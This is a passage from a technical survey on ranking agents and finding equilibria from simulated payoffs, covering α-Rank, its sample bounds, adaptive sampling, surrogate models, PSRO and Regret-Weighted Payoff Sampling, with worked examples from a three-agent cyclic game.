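These probabilities define a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the current one. The chain's stationary distribution π gives the long-run share of time the population spends with each agent, and agents with larger shares rank higher.

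At infinite selection strength, only the sign of x matters. The population accepts any switch to a better agent and rejects any switch to a worse one. The accepted switches form the arrows of a response graph, whose nodes are the agents. A tiny probability of moving against an arrow keeps the stationary distribution unique. Almost all of its weight falls on groups of nodes that the arrows lead into but not out of. *α-Rank* calls these groups Markov–Conley chains. In the three-agent game, the arrows run from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A, so each agent gets a third of the weight. In the flipped game, arrows run from B and C to A and none leaves A, so A gets almost all the weight.

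Selection strength can matter as much as the payoffs. The next table applies the single-population formula to the three-agent game with m = 50.

| Selection strength α | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Weight on A in the flipped game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.595 | 0.140 | 0.265 | 0.935 |
| 10 | 0.526 | 0.200 | 0.274 | 1.000 |
| 100 | 0.337 | 0.331 | 0.331 | 1.000 |
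| infinite | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.000 |

At moderate strengths, A comes first because C has only a small advantage and takes a long time to displace it. At α = 1, A comes first in both games, so an analyst who wants only the top-ranked agent gets the same answer regardless of which agent wins the closest pairing.

The general version gives each player a separate population and ranks strategy profiles instead of agents. It applies to any number of players, and its running time is polynomial in the number of profiles. At infinite selection strength, it gives each of the nine profiles of the three-agent game weight 1/9, and in the flipped game it gives all the weight to the profile in which both players field A.

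### How many samples a ranking needs

Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, proved two bounds for this general version. Let |S| be the number of profiles, K the number of players, and M a number such that all payoffs lie between −M and M. Let Δ be the smallest difference in payoff that any player could see by switching strategies. At infinite selection strength, the ranking is exactly right with probability at least 1 − δ if the analyst runs every profile more than

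8M² ln(2|S|K/δ) / Δ²

times. If every payoff estimate is within Δ/2 of the truth, the difference between two estimates is off by less than Δ and so has the right sign. All the arrows are then correct, and the ranking depends on nothing else. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give the number of samples.

For the three-agent game, subtracting 0.5 from each payoff gives M = 0.5. With nine profiles, two players, Δ = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 32,900 matches per profile, or 296,000 in all. But an analyst who uses the game's symmetry needs only 5,985 matches per pairing, or 17,955 in all, to find every winner.

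The theorem requires more matches because it doesn't use what the analyst already knows. Deciding whether C is a better reply to A than A itself means comparing 0.52 with 0.50. The theorem treats both numbers as unknown, so each estimate must be within 0.01. An analyst who knows that an agent wins half its matches against a copy of itself needs to estimate only the 0.52, and can allow an error of 0.02, which takes a quarter as many matches. The theorem also bounds the errors in 18 payoffs instead of three, which raises the logarithm from 4.8 to 6.6, and it requires matches at all nine profiles instead of three pairings.

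The second theorem covers finite selection strength, where the transition probabilities depend on the sizes of the payoff differences. It guarantees that every weight in π is within ε of its true value if the number of runs per profile exceeds

648M² ln(2|S|K/δ) L² Z² / (ε²g²),

where

- L = 2α exp(2αM) limits how fast a transition probability can change with the payoffs
- g = η(exp(2αM) − 1)/(exp(2αmM) − 1) is a lower limit on the nonzero transition probabilities
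- Z = Σ C(|S|, n) n^|S|, summed over n from 1 to |S| − 1, comes from a general theorem about how changes to a Markov chain affect its stationary distribution.

Unlike the first theorem, this one allows exact ties. But for the three-agent game with α = 1, m = 50 and ε = 0.05, it requires more than 10⁷⁰ matches per profile. The proof has to control the relative error in every transition, and the formula squares both g, which is about 10⁻²², and Z, which is about 3.8 billion. The requirement is this large more because the proof is general than because ranking is difficult. In Rowland and colleagues' experiments, about 1,000 samples per profile gave reasonably accurate finite-α rankings of soccer and poker agents.

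They also proved a bound for Elo. In the three-agent game, playing about 9,350 matches per pairing ensures that each agent's total wins, as predicted by the fitted ratings, are within 0.05 of what perfect data would give. Predictions for individual pairings can still be wrong, because Elo would predict the wrong winners even with perfect data.

### Settling one arrow at a time

Rowland and colleagues' adaptive algorithm, ResponseGraphUCB, doesn't require the analyst to know Δ. It finds the arrows at infinite selection strength as follows.

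1. List every pair of profiles that differ in one player's choice.
2. Pick a profile from a pair still on the list, run it once, and update its average payoffs and confidence intervals.
3. Remove a pair when the deviating player's two intervals no longer overlap.
4. When the list is empty, draw the arrows and compute the ranking.

The paper tests four ways of picking the next profile to run. Uniform sampling picks at random among the profiles that appear in an unsettled pair. Uniform-exhaustive sampling picks a random pair and keeps running its two profiles until the pair is settled. Valence-weighted sampling favours profiles that appear in many unsettled pairs, since one run can help settle several of them. Count-weighted sampling favours the profiles with the fewest runs, since their intervals shrink fastest.

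The stopping test can use Hoeffding intervals or, for win-or-lose results, Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are narrower because they come from exact binomial probabilities. Both have relaxed versions that remove a pair when its intervals overlap by less than a chosen length. These versions need fewer samples but no longer have the guarantee.

To prove that all the arrows are correct with probability at least 1 − δ, Rowland and colleagues divide δ among all the pairs and all the times at which the algorithm might stop. The number of samples is then of order ln(1/(δΔ))/Δ², only a logarithmic factor more than when the gap is known. The constants are also larger. With the intervals from the proof and no use of symmetry, the closest comparison in the three-agent game takes about 235,000 runs of each of its two profiles, seven times the 32,900 that are enough when Δ is known.

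Symmetry helps here too. In a small game with two strategies per player, using it reduced the number of runs from 244 to 20.

Rowland and colleagues then tested the algorithm on three larger problems:

- random two-player zero-sum games with win-or-lose results, excluding games with payoffs too close to 0.5
- a table of results between ten agents trained to play simulated soccer
- Kuhn poker, a very small poker game, with three players who each choose from three agents.

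In the random games, Clopper–Pearson intervals needed fewer samples than Hoeffding intervals. The relaxed Clopper–Pearson test needed roughly a tenth as many samples as the other tests and still got most arrows right. The results for poker were similar.

The soccer game has 900 pairs of profiles to compare, and every strict test used up the limit of 100,000 runs. Under that limit, requiring more certainty made the graph worse, because uniform-exhaustive sampling with a small δ used most of its runs on a few close pairs and left many easier ones unsettled. A larger δ allowed more mistakes per pair but reduced the total number of wrong arrows. An analyst with a fixed number of runs should therefore avoid finishing one pair before starting the next.

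The poker rankings varied much more between trials than the soccer rankings did. Rowland and colleagues suggest this is because more of the payoff differences in poker are close to zero.

If two payoffs are exactly equal, valid intervals for both keep containing the same number, so with high probability the intervals never separate and the algorithm never stops. Rowland and colleagues exclude ties for this reason, but ties are likely whenever a tournament includes two versions of an agent that behave identically. The relaxed test does stop, because short intervals cannot overlap by much, but the direction of the arrow is then arbitrary. In the single-population version of the three-agent game, an exact tie between A and C gives A a weight of 0.6 if the analyst treats it as a tie. Drawing an arrow gives A either a third of the weight or all of it, depending on the arrow's direction.

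### From payoff intervals to ranking intervals

When the budget runs out before every arrow is settled, the analyst can still report a range for each weight. Suppose the analyst has played 1,500 matches per pairing and the observed win rates equal the true ones. Hoeffding's intervals extend 0.04 on either side, so it is clear that A beats B and that B beats C, but C's win rate against A could be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.56. The two possible graphs give these ranges:

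| | Weight if C beats A | Weight if A beats C | Ranking interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 to 1 |
| **B** | 1/3 | 0 | 0 to 1/3 |
| **C** | 1/3 | 0 | 0 to 1/3 |

The analyst can report that A is at least tied for first. An exact tie in a pairing would also leave A first. After only 100 matches per pairing, all three arrows are uncertain and every agent's interval runs from 0 to 1.

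With u uncertain arrows, there are 2ᵘ possible graphs, too many to check one by one in a large game. Rowland and colleagues instead use the average time the Markov chain takes to return to a profile. A profile's weight is one divided by this time, so its largest possible weight comes from the arrows that bring the chain back soonest on average. Finding them is a shortest-path problem with random moves, which standard methods solve efficiently.

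The solver chooses the arrows separately at each profile, so it might point the same arrow in different directions at its two ends. Requiring consistency makes problems of this kind hard in general, but Rowland and colleagues proved that the requirement is unnecessary here. Whenever the two directions differ, the analyst can point the arrow towards the end from which the chain reaches the target sooner, without lengthening the return time. A similar argument works for the smallest possible weight.

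The resulting intervals are valid but may be too wide, because the method treats uncertain arrows as independent. Some combinations of arrows may be impossible for any single set of payoffs within their intervals.

### Sampling for the ranking itself

ResponseGraphUCB uses samples on every arrow, including arrows that can't affect the ranking. For example, if two agents lose to everyone else, which of the two is better doesn't affect the ranking at infinite selection strength. Rashid, Zhang and Ciosek (2021), in *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain*, instead choose samples by how much information they are expected to give about the ranking.

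1. Start with a probability distribution over the whole payoff table, and update it with the results so far.
2. Draw many tables from this distribution and compute the α-Rank of each. The results show how uncertain the ranking is.
3. For each payoff, simulate possible results of sampling it, and repeat step 2 as if each result had happened.
4. Sample the payoff that would reduce the entropy of the rankings most on average.

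Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over different rankings. Rashid and colleagues tested a second criterion, which picks the payoff whose result would move the distribution of rankings furthest. It measures that change by the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The second criterion needs less computation than the first.

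The first test game has two good agents and two bad ones. The good agents always beat the bad ones, and the second good agent should get all the weight because it beats the first 55% of the time. The new method sampled mostly matches between the good agents, while ResponseGraphUCB also spent samples on matches between the bad agents, but their ranking errors were similar. In a larger game with five bad agents and three good agents that beat one another in a cycle, the new method did clearly better with either the Wasserstein criterion or a simple histogram estimate of entropy. A more elaborate entropy estimator performed poorly.

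Both games were unusually difficult for ResponseGraphUCB because the bad agents win exactly half their matches against each other. It can never resolve those ties, and its guarantee doesn't cover them. The histogram version also beat ResponseGraphUCB on random games with four strategies per player, which are a better test of the general claim because exact ties have probability zero.

The method needs a prior, the distribution in step 1. Rashid and colleagues used a Gaussian process, a model in which the payoffs have a joint normal distribution, and tried several values for its variance and for the noise. A Gaussian process can also encode known relationships between payoffs. In one experiment, they had both methods assume that the two payoffs in a match sum to 1 and that all matches between a good agent and a bad one have the same win rate, as do all matches between bad agents. The new method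 then needed far fewer samples than it had without these assumptions, and it far outperformed ResponseGraphUCB. But an analyst who can say which agents are good already knows much of the ranking, and a mistaken assumption would make the method sample the wrong matches.

The theoretical support is also weaker than for ResponseGraphUCB. Rashid and colleagues proved that the probability of a wrong ranking goes to zero for an ideal version that plans all its samples together. The proof doesn't cover the practical version, which plans one step at a time.

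Choosing which payoff to sample next takes a lot of computation. For a table of 16 payoffs, each choice took 80,000 α-Rank calculations, so the chosen payoff was sampled 100 times before the next choice. Each simulated result also had to be counted 100 times, because a single result hardly changed the distribution. This much computation makes sense when a match takes an hour, but not when it takes a millisecond.

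### Leaving pairings out

With hundreds of agents, even one match per pairing may be too many. Du, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating α-Rank from A Few Entries with Low Rank Matrix Completion*, sample a random subset of the pairings, fill in the rest of the table, and compute α-Rank from the result. They assume the table has low rank r, meaning every row is a weighted sum of the same r rows. This is plausible when many agents have similar skills. They prove that on the order of nr log n entries are then enough for n agents, instead of n². For 1,000 agents and rank 10, that is about 69,000 entries out of a million, ignoring constants.

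Real payoff tables vary widely in how well they fit the low-rank assumption. A table of 1,001 Blotto strategies had rank 50, while a table of 888 versions of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, had full rank. Du and colleagues approximated the AlphaStar table with one of rank 32. On selected real-world games, they needed 60–80% fewer entries than the full table, but these experiments used exact payoffs. Their theorem for noisy payoffs contains the same enormous factors as the finite-α bound, so it isn't useful for deciding how many matches to play for each sampled pairing.

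Assuming low rank doesn't help fill in the missing pairing in the three-agent game, because the table has rank 2 after 0.5 is subtracted from every entry, whatever the result between C and A. In larger tables, a small error in a filled-in payoff can reverse the arrow for a close pairing. Rowland and colleagues tried a similar approach on the soccer agents and generally got the smallest ranking errors by filling in log-odds. They suggest adaptive sampling when the analyst can play every profile at least once, and completion otherwise.

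### Comparing language models

Researchers usually compare language models by asking a judge which of two answers to the same prompt is better. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) produces a full ranking by running a sorting algorithm on the models. Each time the algorithm has to compare two models, the analyst collects human judgments until the evidence is strong enough to decide which is better.

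The test works like a series of bets. The analyst starts with an imaginary stake of 1 on each model. After each judgment, the analyst multiplies the stake on the preferred model by 2ν and the other stake by 2(1 − ν), where ν is the estimated win rate of the better model. The analyst stops when either stake reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted chance of error. The stake on the worse model doesn't grow on average, so it reaches 1/α with probability at most α, however often the analyst checks.

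The number of matches this takes is about ln(1/α) divided by the average growth per match in the logarithm of the winning stake. For the three-agent game, with a total error probability of 5%, that is about 200 matches for A against B, 820 for B against C and 5,100 for C against A. The total is about 6,100, compared with 15,600 for Hoeffding's intervals with eight checks. These figures assume that ν equals the true win rate, which the analyst would have to learn from the matches.

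Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also choose the prompts adaptively. A language model predicts which prompts will produce a clear preference, and the analyst uses those more often, then weights the results to correct for the selection. Bad predictions increase the number of judgments needed but don't raise the permitted chance of error. The saving depends on how much prompts differ. If a model wins 90% of the time on one prompt and 60% on another, their formula gives a saving of about 9%. In their experiments, the whole procedure used about 7–22% of the full evaluation budget.

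A sorting algorithm always returns an order, even when the agents beat each other in a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If the algorithm compares A with B and then B with C, it returns A, B, C without playing C against A, so the analyst doesn't learn about the cycle. If it had started with B against C and then C against A, it would have returned B, C, A.

Other methods find only the best model, which takes less data than a full ranking. Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, annotate the queries expected to reveal most about which model is best, which reduced annotation costs by up to 81.8%. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Simulation Experiment for Large Language Model Policy Optimization*, compare prompts and settings for a model and define the best candidate as the one with the highest worst-case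 win rate. A is the best of the three agents by that definition, since its worst win rate is 48%, compared with 45% for C and 40% for B. But their lower bound on the number of comparisons assumes that one candidate beats all the others, which is never true in a cycle.

*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) keeps the cycles and returns an equilibrium mixture for each context instead of a ranking. It measures success by how much an opponent could gain against that mixture, so errors in close pairings matter less than they do for α-Rank. For example, getting the winner between A and C wrong leads to a regret of only 0.02 but triples A's α-Rank weight.

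## Predicting payoffs that were not sampled

Most of the methods so far estimate a profile's payoffs only from runs of that profile. A surrogate is a model that the analyst fits to all the sampled payoffs and uses to predict the payoffs of profiles nobody has run. One run can then improve many estimates, provided the payoffs have the structure the model assumes.

The three-agent game shows how such predictions can be wrong. If an analyst knows that A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 55% of the time, they might fit a model that gives each agent a single strength, with the winning margin equal to the difference in strength. The model predicts that A beats C 65% of the time, but A actually wins 48%. More matches in the two sampled pairings won't correct this, because the model, like Elo, can't represent cycles.

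### Interpolating between strategies

Wellman and colleagues give a small example of prediction using their three-player auction. The analyst has simulated the bidding fractions 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and wants to add 0.4. The simplest prediction is the average of the two neighbours. When both opponents bid 0.3, a player earns 51.5 by bidding 0.3 and 44.2 by bidding 0.5, so the prediction for 0.4 is

(51.5 + 44.2)/2 = 47.85.

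The average over 10,000 runs was 50.48. The method's predictions were more accurate when an opponent changed its bid than when the player did. For a player who bids 0.3 against one opponent at 0.3 and another at 0.4, the method predicts a payoff of (51.5 + 44.7)/2 = 48.1, and the measured payoff was 47.2.

The prediction of 47.85 is too low because the payoff curve bends. Raising the bid from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers the player's payoff by about 1.0, and raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers it by another 6.3, whereas a straight line spreads the loss evenly. A parabola through the payoffs at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 gives 48.85, which is still 1.6 too low. Neither error matters for the equilibrium here, because both predictions are below 51.5, the payoff at 0.3, so the analyst would correctly conclude that nobody gains by switching from 0.3 to 0.4.

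Predicting outside the sampled range is much riskier. For a lone bid of 0.2, the same parabola gives 52.2, which would make switching from 0.3 profitable, but a parabola through the measured payoffs at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 gives 47.3, which would make it unprofitable. The analyst has to simulate the bid of 0.2 to find out.

Vorobeychik and co-authors were the first to fit payoff functions to simulation data by regression, in 2007. The regression predicts players' payoffs from numbers that describe their strategies, such as bidding fractions. It assumes that payoffs vary smoothly with those numbers. Payoffs in a sealed-bid auction with known valuations jump instead, because raising a bid by a cent can turn a losing bid into a winning one. Averaging over random valuations removes most of these jumps.

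An analyst can choose between models by cross-validation, fitting each model to part of the data and measuring its error on the rest. Jordan and Wellman used this in 2009 to decide, for example, whether two strategies were similar enough to pool their samples. Cross-validation measures errors at profiles like the ones already sampled, so it would not have exposed the disagreement at 0.2.

### Learning payoffs against a mixture

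With many players, even a good model of individual payoffs leaves a lot of computation. A strategy's deviation payoff is what it earns on average when all the other players draw their strategies from the same mixture. In the three-player auction, suppose each opponent bids 0.3 or 0.5 with equal probability. Both bid 0.3 a quarter of the time, they bid differently half the time, and both bid 0.5 a quarter of the time. A player who bids 0.3 therefore earns

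51.5/4 + 44.7/2 + 36.9/4 = 44.45.

With 100 interchangeable players and five strategies, the same calculation averages over about 4.4 million combinations of opponents.

In 2019, Sokota and co-authors trained a neural network to predict deviation payoffs directly from a mixture of strategies. To produce a training example, the analyst picks a mixture, draws every opponent's strategy from it, and runs the simulator with the remaining player playing the strategy being evaluated. That player's payoff is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the deviation payoff, so the analyst never needs a payoff table. The analyst then uses the network to find candidate equilibria, samples more mixtures near each one, and retrains the network.

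Smoothness is easier to justify here than for bidding fractions, because in any game a deviation payoff is a polynomial in the weights of the mixture. With many players, though, the polynomial can bend sharply. The method also relies on players being interchangeable, at least within roles. Sokota and co-authors tested it experimentally but gave no bound on the regret of the equilibria it finds.

The same kind of network can cover a family of games if its inputs also include features of the environment, such as the number of goods for sale. *Learning Parameterized Families of Games* (2023) introduced this approach, which lets an analyst study how equilibria change with the environment without building a separate model for each one. The approach assumes that payoffs vary smoothly with these features too. *Learning Bayesian Game Families, with Application to Mechanism Design* (2025) extends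 it to games in which players have private information, such as their own valuations. The analyst then has to divide a fixed number of runs among environments, mixtures and possible private information.

### Using uncertainty to choose the next query

A Gaussian process predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the payoff at every profile. The standard deviation is small near sampled profiles and grows with distance from them. The rate of growth depends on an assumption about how similar payoffs are at nearby profiles. If that assumption is wrong, the standard deviations will be wrong too.

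Wellman and colleagues describe three ways to choose queries with such a model. Al-Dujaili and co-authors estimate a profile's regret by adding one standard deviation to the predicted payoff of each alternative strategy and comparing the highest result with the predicted payoff of the current strategy. They usually query the profile with the lowest estimated regret, but occasionally they pick one at random, with uncertain profiles more likely to be picked. Tay and co-authors compare the upper confidence limit for the alternatives with the lower confidence limit for the current strategy. Picheny and co-authors query either the profile most likely to be an equilibrium or the one whose result should most reduce the uncertainty about where the equilibrium is.

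These methods are mainly useful when strategies are continuous quantities, such as prices, and the analyst is looking for a pure equilibrium. Lanier and colleagues point out that Picheny and co-authors' uncertainty-reduction rule uses the probability that a single cell is the equilibrium, which has no direct counterpart when the equilibrium is mixed.

### Replacing many players with a few

An analyst can also approximate a game that has many interchangeable players with a game that has the same strategies but far fewer players. This assumes that payoffs depend on the approximate share of players using each strategy, not on the exact number.

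The oldest version, hierarchical reduction, gives each player in the small game control of an equal group of players in the full game. When a player in the small game changes strategy, the whole group switches at once, which can hide a profitable deviation. In the five-player version of the auction, each player earns 37.6 when all bid 0.3. A lone player who switches to 0.5 earns 39.2, so this profile is not an equilibrium. If two players switch together, each earns only 36.3, so an analyst who moved players in pairs would wrongly conclude that switching isn't profitable.

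Deviation-preserving reduction, which Wiedenbeck and Wellman introduced in 2012, fixes this problem. Each player in the small game controls one player in the full game and treats every other player in the small game as a block. To reduce n players to p, the analyst sets

u⁽ᵖ⁾(s; t_2, …, t_p) = u(s; each of t_2, …, t_p repeated (n − 1)/(p − 1) times).

To reduce the five-player auction to three players, for instance, the analyst needs the payoff of bidding 0.5 when one opponent bids 0.3 and the other bids 0.7. The analyst takes this payoff from the full-game profile in which one player bids 0.5, two bid 0.3 and two bid 0.7. The player bidding 0.5 earns 27.5 there. With p = 2, the method becomes the older twins reduction, in which all the opponents form a single block.

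Reducing the number of players helps most in large games. A game with 216 players and five strategies has about 95 million distinct profiles, but reducing it to six players requires runs at only 630 of them.

A pure profile in which every player uses the same strategy is an equilibrium of the reduced game exactly when it is an equilibrium of the full game, because the reduction preserves the effect of one player switching. Mixed equilibria are only approximate, because grouping opponents into blocks makes lopsided choices more likely. If four opponents each choose between two strategies with equal probability, all four choose the same one an eighth of the time, compared with half the time if they act as two blocks.

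The approximation can be arbitrarily bad in the worst case. In financial market games with up to 216 agents, Brinkman reduced the players to four or six and found that the resulting regret was small compared with the models' own variability. An analyst can make the same check by treating the reduced game's equilibrium as a candidate and measuring its regret with runs of the full game. This requires relatively few profiles if the equilibrium's support is small.

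### Keeping part of the game tree

Simulations usually unfold over time, and runs of different strategy profiles may pass through the same situations. A payoff table leaves out this overlap. In *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman use the overlap by recording which chance events and moves occurred in each run.

In their example, one player moves, and then event A or B occurs by chance, with probabilities that depend on the move. The other player sees the event but not the move, and then acts. The analyst runs one profile ten times. The first player's payoffs average 97.5 in the six runs with event A and 93.5 in the four runs with event B. The ordinary estimate is the average over all ten runs, 95.9.

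The analyst has also run a second profile ten times, with the same first move but a different reply, and event A occurred in five of those runs. The reply comes after the event and can't affect its probability, so the analyst can combine the runs and estimate the probability of A as 11/20 = 0.55. The improved estimate for the first profile is

0.55 × 97.5 + 0.45 × 93.5 = 95.7.

This works only if the analyst knows the order of moves and chance events and the simulator reports the events. The model can leave out most of the tree, as long as the parts it keeps are in the right order.

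Konicki and colleagues prove that the bound on the largest payoff error shrinks by a factor of 1/√c, where c is the number of simulated profiles whose plays share the first move on a path. With c = 4, the bound is half as large, which would otherwise take four times as many runs. This is the best case, and it requires plays that overlap all the way to the final payoffs. If event A were certain and each profile led to a different final payoff, the plays would share the first move but there would be nothing to combine, so the tree and the table would give identical estimates.

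In experiments on three artificial games, tree models had much lower payoff errors than tables built with the same simulation budget. Including even one chance event in the tree greatly reduced the error, and including more reduced it further. In the largest game, which had three rounds of chance events and moves, the table's average error grew as the experimenters added strategies without increasing the budget, but the tree's did not.

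### Tables that grow every round

Those experiments used policy-space response oracles (PSRO) to add strategies. Each player starts with one or a few strategies, usually neural networks, and the analyst repeats four steps.

1. Run the simulator to estimate the payoffs for every combination of the current strategies.
2. Solve this empirical game to get a mixture for each player.
3. For each player, train a new strategy by reinforcement learning as an approximate best response to the other players' mixtures.
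4. Add the new strategies and return to step 1, stopping when they no longer gain much.

In *Policy Space Response Oracles*, Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024) trace the procedure back to the double oracle algorithm (McMahan and co-authors, 2003). Double oracle uses exact payoffs and exact best responses to an equilibrium of the current table. In a finite game, it always reaches an equilibrium of the full game, though it may have to add every strategy first.

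Adding a strategy can increase regret. Wellman and colleagues give a four-strategy game in which adding the strategies in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 produces equilibria whose regrets in the full game are 3, 4, 5 and 0. PSRO therefore allows other mixtures in step 2. For example, giving every strategy a minimum probability prevents the new strategy from training only against the few that the current equilibrium uses. If the mixture is always uniform, the procedure becomes fictitious play, in which each player responds to the average of past play.

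When two players have k strategies each, giving each player one more adds 2k + 1 cells to the payoff table. At 14 strategies each, the table has 196 cells to estimate. Bighashdel and colleagues suggest learned payoff models as a remedy for games with many players. Errors in the table also affect later strategies, because each new strategy is trained against the mixture computed from the table.

Konicki and colleagues found that PSRO reached regrets at least as low with a tree model as with a table, and in fewer rounds. But solving a tree can take a long time. In one of their games, PSRO with a tree took between three minutes and five hours, depending on the solver, while PSRO with a table finished within six minutes.

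### Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling

Lanier and colleagues designed Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling (RWPS) to reduce the simulation in step 1 of PSRO for two-player games. It simulates a few cells, predicts the rest, and keeps every simulated payoff for later rounds.

1. Describe each strategy by a list of numbers, called an embedding, without running the simulator. For a neural network, this can be the mean and standard deviation of its actions in 32 fixed test situations. The simplest embedding is a tag that only says which strategy it is.
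2. Train three small neural networks to predict a cell's payoffs from the embeddings of its two strategies. Each network trains on its own random resample of all the cells simulated so far. The average of their predictions fills the empty cells, and the spread of the predictions, σ̂, measures the uncertainty.
3. Make 32 versions of the table. Each keeps a random 80% of the strategies and all their simulated payoffs, and draws the other payoffs from normal distributions with the predicted mean and spread. Solve every version, and average each player's mixtures to get p̄ and q̄.
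4. Move these averages a quarter of the way towards the uniform mixture, to get p̃ and q̃, and give each unsimulated cell the score p̃_i q̃_j σ̂_ij.
5. With probability 0.85, simulate the cell with the highest score. Otherwise, simulate a random cell.
6. Repeat step 5 until a third of the budget is gone, then return to step 2. When the whole budget is gone, retrain the networks and solve the completed table.

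With fewer than eight simulated cells, a simpler model that estimates only row and column effects replaces the networks.

A cell's score is high when the cell is likely to be part of the equilibrium and the surrogate's predictions of its payoffs are uncertain. Solving 32 tables takes little time compared with running the simulator, so the analyst can estimate the equilibrium repeatedly.

The order of averaging and multiplying matters. Suppose that both players field A in half the versions of the three-agent game and both field C in the other half. A never meets C, so multiplying the players' probabilities within each version and then averaging gives that pairing a weight of zero. Averaging each player's mixture first and then multiplying gives it a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

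If both players field A in all 32 versions, that product is also zero, even though A against C is the pairing that would reveal the profitable deviation. Moving the averages towards the uniform mixture gives A a weight of 0.833 and the other two agents 0.083 each. The score of A against C is then 0.069σ̂, ten times that of B against C if their uncertainties are equal.

### Why predictions cannot choose every query

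Suppose C's embedding is identical to that of an older, much weaker version of C, which the analyst has simulated many times. The surrogate predicts that C is weak too, and all three networks give similar predictions, so C's cells get low scores. If the analyst always follows the scores, C may never play a match.

Lanier and colleagues turn this into a proof. They consider any deterministic rule that chooses which cells to simulate using only the embeddings and the payoffs simulated so far. They assume that, in a game where one strategy is a copy of a weak one, the rule never simulates the copy. They then replace the copy with a strong strategy that has the same embedding. The rule still has the same information, so it makes the same choices and never simulates the strong strategy. The regret of the resulting equilibrium stays above a fixed amount that depends on the game.

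The argument applies only if there is a strategy that the rule has never simulated against any opposing strategy. Random queries eventually reach every strategy, and so can a systematic check, such as simulating all of a player's strategies against every strategy in the opponent's estimated mixture.

Random queries made little difference in the experiments, which contained no deliberately misleading embeddings. Retraining the surrogate more often helped more. On Colonel Blotto, with a budget of 20% of the cells and no random queries, the regret was 0.073 with retraining after every cell and 0.163 with retraining after every 64 cells.

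### A certificate from simulated payoffs

The analyst never learns how wrong the surrogate is about cells that nobody has simulated. Let β be its largest error on those cells. For each of a player's strategies, add up the probability that the opponent's mixture puts on unsimulated cells, and let w be the largest such total for either player. Lanier and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of the computed equilibrium is at most

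2(ζ + βw) + γ,

where γ is the regret left by the solver and ζ is the margin for noise,

ζ = σ √(2[ln(4N/δ) + ln log₂(2m)] / m).

Here N is the number of cells, m is the smallest number of runs at any simulated cell, and σ is the noise level, which the analyst must know or bound. The term ln log₂(2m) keeps the margin valid even though the analyst uses earlier results to choose which cells to sample.

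No data can bound β, but the analyst can make w zero by simulating the whole confirmation set of the computed equilibrium. The surrogate's errors then don't affect the guarantee. If the new payoffs change the equilibrium, the analyst simulates whatever is missing from the new confirmation set and solves again. Each round of simulation completes at least one more row or column, so the process must end, though in the worst case the analyst simulates the whole table.

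If the budget runs out first, the analyst can still calculate a certificate by assuming the worst about the missing cells. Filling every unsimulated cell with the highest possible payoff can't underestimate any deviation. The equilibrium payoff itself must come from simulated cells, or from the lowest possible payoff where those are missing. Let D⁺ be a player's payoffs filled in with the maximum, and D̂ the table the solver used. Then

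regret ≤ max_i Σ_j q̂_j D⁺_ij − Σ_i Σ_j p̂_i q̂_j D̂_ij + 2ζ + γ,

and the certificate is the larger of the two players' values.

Suppose the estimated equilibrium of the three-agent game is for both players to field A, and the analyst has measured B against A but not C against A. C might win every match against A, so the certificate is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, before the margin for noise. If the analyst then measures C's win rate against A as 52%, the certificate falls to 0.02 plus the margin.

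Keeping the margin for noise small takes the most samples. The table shows how many are needed when the confirmation set has 80 of 441 cells, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 on payoffs between 0 and 1, and δ = 0.05. It excludes the solver's own regret.

| Certified regret | Runs per cell | Runs in all |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 4 | 320 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 1,280 |
| 0.10 | 101 | 8,080 |
| 0.05 | 408 | 32,640 |

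Simulating all 441 cells four times each takes 1,764 runs.

The maximum payoffs should be used only in the certificate. When Lanier and colleagues also used them to compute the equilibrium, every unsimulated cell looked like the best option, and they had to simulate 90–97% of the table before they could certify anything.

### Experiments with growing tables

Lanier and colleagues compared the methods on two of the 21-strategy games that they also used to test their error bounds. In the game with hidden qualities, the payoffs are simple products of those qualities, which the embedding reveals. In the small Colonel Blotto game, each player divides five soldiers among three fields that the players value differently. Each simulated cell was an average of four runs.

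Each method ran for 12 rounds of PSRO, during which the number of strategies per player grew from three to 14. In each round, it could simulate 5% of the payoff table, for a total of 256 runs. The results table gives the final regret in the full game, averaged over 16 random seeds.

| Method | Runs | Hidden qualities | Colonel Blotto |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWPS | 256 | 0.024 | 0.082 |
| Minimum-regret-first search | 256 | 0.091 | 0.222 |
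| Information-gain search | 256 | 0.113 | 0.276 |
| Random cells, no surrogate | 256 | 0.113 | 0.293 |
| Progressive sampling | 256 | 0.223 | 0.627 |
| Every cell simulated | 784 | 0.036 | 0.045 |

RWPS did best among the methods with the same budget. In the first round, when its table was empty, it did worse than minimum-regret-first search on the game with hidden qualities (0.262 against 0.180), but it pulled ahead as simulated payoffs accumulated. Simulating every cell took three times as many runs as RWPS. It gave clearly lower regret on Blotto, but the difference on the game with hidden qualities was not statistically significant.

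Blotto is harder because its equilibria use about 12 strategies per player, so the confirmation set contains 82% of the cells. In the game with hidden qualities, equilibria use two strategies per player and the set contains 18%. In a separate test on complete 21-by-21 tables of that game, simulating only the confirmation set and predicting the rest gave a regret of 0.017, compared with 0.033 when every cell was simulated. Prediction can be more accurate because an average of four runs is quite noisy, while a model of the right form combines information from many cells. On Blotto, where the model fits badly, regret was 0.062 with prediction and 0.043 with full simulation.

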